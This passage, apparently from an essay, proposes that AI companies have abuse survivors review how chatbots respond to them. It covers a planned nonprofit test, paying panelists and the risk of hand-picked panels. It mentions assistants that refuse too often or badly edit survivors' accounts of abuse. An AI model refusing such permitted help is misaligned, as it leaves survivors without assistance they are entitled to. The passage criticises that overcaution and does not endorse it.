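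Finally, companies could consult survivors on the tests. They already ask outside experts about other groups. For example, the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules for teenagers. Our Wave, the US nonprofit, is in the early stages of designing a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in which survivors themselves would review the replies. According to Holden, it would cover crisis responses, consistency across different kinds of survivors, and replies to people who haven't yet named what happened to them. That last group includes many people writing about the abuse for the first time. The plan doesn't mention editing, so that would need to be added.

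Survivors should be paid for this work and offered support, since they would be reading refusals and bad edits of accounts like their own. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a nonprofit may struggle to.

The harder problem is that survivors disagree. Some want an assistant to help with every word they wrote, while others may prefer one that refuses too often. Panel volunteers are also likely to be people who can already talk about the abuse. A company could choose a few agreeable members and cite their approval whenever someone complained. An independent organisation could make that more difficult by recruiting the panel and publishing its disagreements along with the scores.
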